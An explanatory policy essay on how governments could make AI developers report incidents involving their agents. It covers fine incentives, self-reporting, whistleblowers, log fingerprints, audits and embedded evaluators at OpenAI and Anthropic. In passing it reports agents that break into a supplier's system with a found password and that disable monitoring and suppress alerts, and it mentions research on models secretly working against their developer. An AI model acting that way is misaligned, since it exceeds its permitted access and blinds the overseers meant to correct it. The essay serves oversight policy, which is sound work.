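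The developer also chooses how to word its report. "The agent completed four orders using available credentials" and "the agent found a password and broke into a supplier's system" could describe the same log. Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds this problem in a federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June. Under that framework, a developer would write its own safety framework, report on it, and decide what to redact. The permitted reasons for redaction include trade secrets and "proprietary information", which Khan considers broad enough to cover almost anything.

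The unit may need the developer's help to understand the report. Khan notes that the US government lacks access to the models, the most advanced testing methods and the developers' talent. OpenAI's review of past agent tests covered more data than any office could search without software. The best software for reading agents' logs may well be a model made by one of the companies under review. Under OpenAI's proposal, the Commerce Department's AI centre would develop some of its methods with the firms it measures. This would bring in expertise quickly, but the firms could steer the centre towards tests they do well on.

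### When staying silent pays

A developer that cares only about money will report an incident if

*R* < *p* × *F*.

*R* is the burden that reporting places on the developer, including staff time, lawyers, follow-up questions and bad press. *p* is the chance that the authorities find out anyway, and *F* is the penalty for not reporting.

Suppose a report costs $3 million, about what OpenAI spends on six days of its review. SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, so silence would cost less than reporting even if discovery were certain. The fine alone would not be enough to make the company report. The table compares this cap with the largest penalties under two other sets of rules, treating a euro as a dollar.

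| Rules | Largest penalty | Chance of discovery above which reporting pays |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | None is high enough |
| FRONTIER Act, incident hidden for 100 days | $100 million | 3% |
| EU AI Act, turnover of €20 billion | €600 million | 0.5% |

Courts and regulators seldom impose the maximum, and California might count one hidden incident as several violations. A developer may also fear the scandal more than the fine. If being caught would cost it $50 million in lost business on top of the fine, and the chance of discovery is 10%, staying silent has an expected cost of $5.1 million, so the company reports. The fine accounts for $100,000 of that, about 2%. A company with less to lose from bad publicity would stay silent.

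In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), the economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell proposed fining people who report their own violations slightly less than the penalty they could expect, on average, if they stayed silent. Suppose Company A has broken its own safety framework, which SB 53 also punishes with up to $1 million, and has a 10% chance of being caught. At the maximum fine, staying silent has an expected cost of $100,000, so the state could offer a fine of $99,000 to a company that reports itself.

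Company A would save $1,000 on average by accepting. It would have almost no extra reason to be careless, because a violation would still cost it about the same. The state would save the expense of investigating a company that has already confessed, and the company would face a known penalty instead of an uncertain one. A full pardon would work less well, because a company that planned to confess every time could then violate its framework without penalty.

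The result needs several assumptions that fit AI badly:

- The company knows that it has broken the rule.
- Reporting costs it nothing except the reduced fine.
- The state can estimate the chance of discovery.
- Investigators keep looking for those who stay silent.

If the report costs Company A $3 million in other ways, a lower fine cannot offset that cost, because the expected fine was only $100,000. The state would have to make reports less costly for the company or make hidden incidents easier to find.

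### Protecting the company that reports

American aviation makes reporting less risky by limiting how the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, may use reports. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send safety reports to NASA, which removes their names. The regulator may not use these reports to punish anyone, except where they concern accidents or crimes. A pilot who reports within ten days can also avoid a fine or suspension for an unintentional violation, if the regulator has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years.

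*Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposes copying part of this for AI by sending reports to NIST, a standards institute with no enforcement role. Removing names from reports would protect a developer much less than it protects a pilot, because there are so few frontier developers. A legal promise about how the state may use a report would therefore matter more. In its complaint against OpenAI, California uses as evidence a figure that the company itself gave the state, which will make other developers' lawyers cautious.

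The protection could help Company A a lot. Suppose $2 million of its $3 million reporting cost comes from the risk that the state will use the report in court, and being caught not reporting would cost it $51 million in fines and lost business. Without the protection, reporting makes financial sense if the chance of discovery is above about 6%. The protection would remove the $2 million and lower that threshold to about 2%.

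But a careless developer could also run a reckless test, report it promptly, and then claim that nothing in the report can be used against it. Lawmakers can reduce this risk by protecting the report but not the facts in it. Company A could keep its written account out of court but would still have to hand over the original logs on request. Lawmakers could also exclude deliberate violations, serious harm, and reports that leave out important facts from protection. Each exclusion brings back some of the fear that the protection was meant to remove, so the law has to define exclusions narrowly.

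### Employees, cloud providers and victims

Whistleblowers make discovery more likely. Suppose 20 employees know about a hidden incident and each has a 2% chance of telling the authorities. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%.

If the law protects only three of them and the others keep quiet, the chance drops to about 6%. California's protection has this weakness because it covers only employees whose work concerns the risk of critical safety incidents.

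In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni reports that former colleagues are afraid to speak. SB 53 protects warnings to the attorney general or a federal authority, but that protection would not obviously cover a conversation with an evaluator.

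An employee's tip doesn't have to prove anything by itself. Under ARI's plan, a whistleblower's disclosure could prompt a "for-cause" examination, and examiners would then look at the records. That check matters because an employee may bear a grudge, and one person rarely sees all of an incident.

Cloud providers can confirm how much compute a developer used and might notice unusual traffic, but they cannot tell from it whether an agent was disobeying its instructions. They also have commercial reasons not to inform on a large customer, and some have invested in the developers they serve. A legal duty to report a few measurable facts would be easier for them to meet than a duty to judge whether something looks suspicious, but it would not cover developers that run their own data centres.

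Victims have better evidence of the damage, but some, like Services Australia, do not notice the intrusion. A unit could combine victims' reports with developers' reports. If a hospital reports an automated intrusion on 4 May and no developer has mentioned one, the unit could send the time and network addresses to every frontier developer and ask whether the agent was theirs. A developer that had quietly decided the event did not qualify for reporting would then have to answer the unit directly.

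Outsiders can also compare a company's conduct with its published promises. In February 2026, a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken California's AI safety law with its model GPT-5.3-Codex (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI disagreed, and the attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. Settling an accusation based on published documents may still require private ones.

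### Keeping the logs, and checking what they leave out

A duty to keep logs would prevent some disputes about what happened, but agents can interfere with the records. In early October OpenAI reported that agents it used internally could disable monitoring and suppress its alerts, according to the Associated Press. Logs are much more useful if the agent cannot reach the system that stores them.

Full logs are also enormous, and they contain trade secrets and sometimes users' personal data, so a government office may not want copies. It could instead ask for a daily cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from a file, which changes if anyone edits the file. Company A would keep the logs. If an investigation began in June, officials could recalculate the fingerprint for 3 March and check whether the company had altered that day's records. The method cannot recover anything the company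 failed to log.

Auditors can look for incidents that a developer saw but did not report. Suppose Company A's monitors flagged 2,000 events last year and the company reported none of them, although ten met the criteria. An auditor who examines 100 at random has roughly a 40% chance of finding at least one of the ten:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

If there is only one hidden incident, the chance is 5%. The auditor also depends on the company for the list of 2,000 events, so poor monitoring would make the audit results look better than they should.

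OpenAI's federal proposal includes yearly audits, and Illinois law will also require them from 2028. Khan objects that these audits would test whether a company follows its own framework, not whether its public reports are complete. Khan suggests that developers file an unredacted copy confidentially with a regulator, and that an independent party decide disputes about redactions.

ARI would have government examiners do the work at first, an arrangement partly modeled on the Federal Reserve's permanent supervision of the largest American banks. Licensed private verifiers could assist later. In the final phase, the developer would choose one verifier for each type of risk and the government would assign another. A developer could still choose a friendly verifier, but it could not stop the government-assigned one from disagreeing.

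Governments may struggle to hire enough examiners. ARI thinks the main difficulty will be the volume of work, not a lack of competence, and it wants dedicated funding and special powers over pay. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers in the United States and thinks that, with so few, the government might examine them faster and more independently than a new private industry could.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

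In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Altman spoke of "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Evaluators with that access could see training runs, failed tests and internal alerts that a company would leave out of its reports.

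More than 100 researchers and others signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It asks for full editorial control, payment that does not depend on the findings, and evaluators that have no other significant business with the company. It also asks for several organisations inside each company, with the freedom to disagree publicly.

On the same day, 18 September, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what evaluators may see or how they report. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the two firms already ran a joint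 business group, which seems to conflict with the letter's condition about other business. Anthropic will also pay for Accenture's work, though it has discussed pilots with non-profits, which would use their own money.

Publication was harder to agree on. As late as 5 October, both companies sought strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to unnamed sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that trade secrets would reach rivals. Anthropic told Reuters that it let evaluators it already knew draw their own conclusions and decide what to publish, but reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports.

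Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a team from METR had started receiving employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, another outside evaluator, and had begun talks with several organisations, including Hugging Face.

OpenAI followed on 16 November, the day California sued it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the assignments. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes OpenAI's terms for the others.

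| Organisation | Assignment at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months, studying whether models secretly work against their developer and whether OpenAI would notice |
| Goodfire | Examining the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers monitor and correct training |
| METR | Looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, including failures that its own monitors missed |
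| Transluce | Six weeks on site, reviewing how good OpenAI's own alignment tests are |

Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but argues that it does not fulfil Altman's promise, and the terms support that view. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which would deter most whistleblowers. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

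Apollo also cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that staff noticed an incident on 3 March, but the company's report gives 24 March. If Apollo cannot verify the earlier date from logs and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo cannot publish that date. It can disclose that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. These rights are valuable because they let readers learn what the evaluators could not examine.

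None of the four has the stated task of checking whether OpenAI reports every incident it should. METR comes closest, since it may find failures that OpenAI missed, but its first assignment covers only one training run. A screening unit would gain much more if evaluators were legally required to tell it about incidents they believed a company had wrongly left out. But if companies could still choose whether to invite evaluators, they might invite fewer or show them less.

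California Governor Newsom's November recommendations would require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The state has also recently enacted a framework for independent verification organisations and a register of AI auditors. In 2025, Bommasani and colleagues recommended that states give outside evaluators legal safe harbours so that they could investigate with less fear of being sued.

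### The case against compulsion

A unit that receives detailed reports from every frontier developer would hold a record of their worst weaknesses. A spy who now has to break into five companies could target the unit instead. Khan's proposal for unredacted copies would add to this risk. The unit could leave the most dangerous details with the developer and keep only a summary and a digital fingerprint, but then it would depend on the developer again whenever it needed more. The better compromise is probably to collect full details only for incidents that other organisations must act on, and to delete them once the danger has passed.

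Companies also object to losing trade secrets. In December 2025 the AI company xAI sued to block a California law that requires developers to disclose their training data, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The trade-secret argument is weaker against a confidential report to an official than against publication, though a leak would do similar damage.

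Compulsory reporting may also discourage companies from looking for incidents. Suppose Company A can buy better monitoring for $500,000, with a 50% chance that it finds an incident which costs $3 million to report. The expected cost of looking is

$500,000 + 0.5 × $3,000,000 = $2,000,000.

If the duty to report starts only with discovery, a company can avoid it by not looking. Not every company would do this, because it would also miss the chance to fix a fault that could cause a much more expensive accident. A legal minimum for monitoring would deal with the problem more directly than a higher fine for failing to report. OpenAI has asked California for such a minimum, though Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company had opposed the law it wanted to strengthen.

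Croxton and colleagues want reporting to be voluntary. They proposed a federal hub that would ask companies for as little information as possible and keep sensitive details confidential, at an estimated cost of $10–25 million a year. Companies that let the hub share redacted versions of their incident reports could see the data earlier or more fully than others. The proposal also covers dangerous capabilities and other hazards that have not yet caused harm, which most mandatory rules leave out. Croxton and colleagues expect companies to take part because doing so would earn them public trust and goodwill from regulators.

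The record before 2026 partly supports that hope. The Future of Life Institute reviewed what developers had disclosed by November 2025. It listed eight OpenAI reports since February 2024 on malicious uses of its models, and two from Anthropic in 2025. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had also agreed to share information on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, though it was unclear how the agreement worked in practice. Anthropic had promised to notify the US government if a model needed stronger protection than its second safety level, and Google said it aimed to share information about serious unresolved risks. The Institute found no comparable promise from OpenAI, Meta or xAI, and no published system for reporting serious incidents at any of the five companies.

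Most of these disclosures were about other people's behaviour. When OpenAI reports that a foreign influence campaign used ChatGPT, it is like a bank reporting a customer. OpenAI did explain publicly why it withdrew an update that made a model too flattering, but users could already see that fault.

Companies disclosed much more about their own agents in 2026, including incidents that the victims might never have noticed. But OpenAI's wave of disclosures came after Hugging Face had announced the attack, and by August a coalition of 15 states was demanding transparency from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. OpenAI's openness in that period is therefore weak evidence of what it would disclose without pressure.

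A voluntary system also penalises the first company to be frank. If one developer publishes 80 incidents and its four rivals publish none, customers may conclude that it is the most dangerous, when it may just be the only one that searched its records. A mandate would reduce that disadvantage, because each company's reports would appear beside its rivals', and a developer that reported none would face questions about why.
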